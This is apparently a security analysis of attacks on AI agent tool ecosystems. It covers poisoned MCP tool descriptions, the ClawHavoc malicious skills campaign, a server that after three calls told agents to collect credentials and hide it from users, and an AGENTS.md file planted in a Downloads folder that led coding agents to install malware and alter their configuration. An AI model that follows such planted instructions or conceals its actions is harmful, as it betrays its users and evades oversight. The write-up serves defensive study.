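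The classification relied on the names of tools and their inputs. According to Blanco, a tool counted as a source if it was called something like `fetch` or `search`, or had an input such as `url`. It counted as a sink if it was called something like `send` or `delete`, or had an input such as `command` or `query`. By these rules, an ordinary search tool whose only input is `query` would count as both. Finding out how many of the 59 tools are dangerous would require reading their code.

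Even a perfect count of risky combinations would not show how many tools authors failed to disclose. For example, a tool that fetches a web page and saves the contents to a database both reads and acts, but its description might tell the user so. The count is still useful to someone deciding which tools an agent should have at the same time.

An audit can also miss tools. The analysis counted no tools from three servers because they registered their tools through their own frameworks instead of the standard development kit.

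### Searches for hidden instructions

Tool descriptions that contain instructions meant to hijack the model are a well-known danger in the laboratory. Surveys of published servers have found few. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined tools from four registries, and *AgentBound* (2025) cites an earlier survey that ran a scanner on a small group of servers:

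| Survey | Material checked | Flagged for suspicious text | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | None | The scanner looked for obvious wording and could miss disguised instructions |
| *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | 31,058 tools | Up to 18 servers | Five seem to have mentioned other tools innocently |
| Survey cited in *AgentBound* | 73 servers | 5% | About four servers, according to one scanner |
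| Analysis described by Blanco | 1,384 tools | 9 descriptions | All nine were harmless when a person read them |

One of those nine harmless descriptions, from a Google Workspace server, contained an instruction in capital letters that the model must call another tool first. An attacker could use the same wording, so a person needs to review what a scanner flags.

Scanners disagree even more when they look for risk in general. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) compares two results from 2026. In a July study of 64,611 servers, existing scanners rated 96.89% as risky, and the researchers concluded that the scanners' signals were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk group, so the two results can't both be a good guide to how many servers a user should avoid.

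Many of a scanner's findings can also be wrong. Kraishan reviewed 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. The share ranged from 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for places where an attacker might inject commands.

Scanners also miss attacks. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. A scanner called mcp-scan detected four of the servers. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, which are easier to recognise than harmful code behind an ordinary description. Scanners may have improved since then, but a clean result in 2025 didn't mean that a server was safe.

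When malicious plugins are rare, even a good scanner can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 plugins, of which 30 are malicious. A scanner catches 27 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or about 199. Only about 12% of the 226 flagged plugins are malicious. The marketplace has to pay people to examine them all or remove many honest authors' work.

### ClawHavoc and other malicious skills

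The clearest evidence of deliberate harm comes from marketplaces for skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that show an agent how to do a task. Qu and colleagues report that attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign planted over 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. The attackers disguised the skills as tools for cryptocurrency wallets, trading and office work. Installing or running them could deliver programs that stole passwords, browser data, wallets and documents.

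This was a real campaign rather than a demonstration, but the figure is the number of skills, not victims. The harm also depends on how many people installed each skill.

A list of the agent's tools might not have revealed these programs, which could search for wallets without using the model. A sandbox could limit what they find, and better marketplace checks could keep them off the user's computer.

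The problem seems to have grown in the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET analyzed 900,000 skills in public repositories. The number that ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 (about 0.3% of the 900,000), and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000 (about 2.8%).

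ESET's counts may have risen because attackers became more active, because there were more skills to examine, or because its detection improved. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many skills there were at the start of the year.

One package described by ESET resembles an undisclosed tool. It offered legitimate security testing features, but it could also steal credentials and keep privileged access to a computer. Its users knew they were installing something powerful, but they didn't know everything it could do.

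Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. That is much higher than ESET's 0.3%, but the two figures don't conflict, because a vulnerability is a weakness that someone else might exploit, and an honest author can easily leave one in a skill.

Marketplace review makes mistakes in both directions. ClawHub let in ClawHavoc's malicious skills, and it has also wrongly marked hundreds of other skills as suspicious. Stricter settings would probably catch more malicious skills but also lead to more appeals from publishers whose skills were wrongly marked.

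### The server that changed after three calls

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security found a server that behaved well until its user had started to rely on it (Fogel, 2026, *Deadbugz*). The server was named `productivity-suite` and offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.

The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it replaced the ordinary descriptions in its tool list with instructions for the agent to look for passwords and login keys and to hide this from the user. The tools' names could stay the same. Pillar triggered the change on the live server with harmless requests and confirmed that the new text matched the server's public source code.

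A reviewer who connected, read the list and tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong. Reading the source code would have exposed the trick in this case, but the operator of a remote server doesn't have to publish the code the server actually runs. MCP's rule against such changes doesn't stop a malicious operator, but a host that had pinned the original definitions could have detected the change when it next fetched the list.

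The attacker tried to reach users through other people's projects. On 10 August, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files, in 74 minutes. Seventeen of them added the remote server to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's computer, and two tried to get the server listed in directories. If a maintainer had accepted one of the 17, people using the project's settings might have connected to the server without choosing to.

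When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged through GitHub's usual process. Fogel names no victims. The attempt was real, and the server behaved as Pillar describes, but the account contains no evidence that it stole anything.

In 2025, a counterfeit package called `postmark-mcp` had already gained users when an update made it secretly copy outgoing emails. The package's code caused the harm, even when the model had a legitimate reason to call the email tool. If the copies went through the same mail service as the originals, restricting which servers the package could contact would not have stopped them. The model never supplied the extra address, so a check on each email's recipients would have had to run after the package's code prepared the message.

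### Instructions planted in a downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, October 2026) describes the last case, in which a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install a software package known to be malicious. Forever's product blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The case did not begin with a plugin or an MCP server.

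The agent was following an `AGENTS.md` file in the user's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give a coding agent standing instructions for a project, and OpenAI's Codex reads the file when it starts in the same folder. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

Weizman and Samet attribute the file in the customer's Downloads folder to a website. A web page can save a file there without the user clicking anything, and can choose the file's name. They built a page that did this, then ran the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The tests show that a website could plant such a file and that an agent could follow its instructions, but not that a website planted the one on the customer's computer.

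The planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration. A coding agent's configuration can include MCP servers, so the same method could register a server the user had never heard of. The server's undisclosed tools would then be available in later sessions, possibly even after the user deleted the file. Blocking the agent from changing its configuration would prevent this, as would asking the user before connecting to any new server.

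Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its customers aren't a random sample of computer users. The first figure is a share of customers rather than sessions, so one employee running an agent in that folder once might be enough for a whole company to be counted.

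### What the attackers relied on

| Case | How far it got | What the attacker used | Did the attack need an undisclosed tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Over 1,000 skills on a public marketplace | Malicious skills that delivered harmful programs | No |
| `postmark-mcp` | An update to a package that people already used | Malicious code in the package | No |
| `productivity-suite` | A live server and 23 pull requests, with no known victims | New instructions in tool descriptions | No |
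| Planted `AGENTS.md` file | One customer's computer, where a security product blocked it | Instructions in a file | No, but the method could add one |

None of these attackers needed to add a tool and hope the model would call it. This fits the earlier argument that someone who can run code on the user's computer has easier ways to steal data. These cases don't show that undisclosed tools are rare, because security companies mostly report incidents in which they recognised malware or a known attack.

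A `send_report` tool that an honest author forgot about contains no malware to detect. If an attacker used it through prompt injection to steal a file, the host's log would show an installed plugin sending an email, which is normal for an email tool. The user might never connect the theft with the plugin, and a company that did might not disclose the incident publicly.

### Why the counts don't give a rate

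Some evidence disappears before anyone can study it. Of the 17,190 servers in the MCP registry with a usable link to a GitHub repository, Kraishan found that 2,548 linked to a repository that no longer existed. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Most were probably abandoned projects, but marketplaces also remove malicious packages, and later surveys will undercount those unless the marketplace keeps a public record of removals.

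The share of servers with a problem may differ from the share of users affected. At least half of the servers whose code Kraishan scanned had no more than one star on GitHub, so many may have hardly any users. If 10% of servers have a problem, that may affect very few people if those servers are all obscure, or most people if they include the most popular one. Popularity was only a weak sign of safety in Kraishan's data, so popular servers may have the problem too.

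Calculating an incident rate requires knowing the number of installations. Ten thefts among 2,000 installations would be a rate of 0.5%, while ten among two million would be 0.0005%. Marketplaces could make such estimates possible by publishing how many people had installed each package before it was removed, why it was removed, and which versions were affected.
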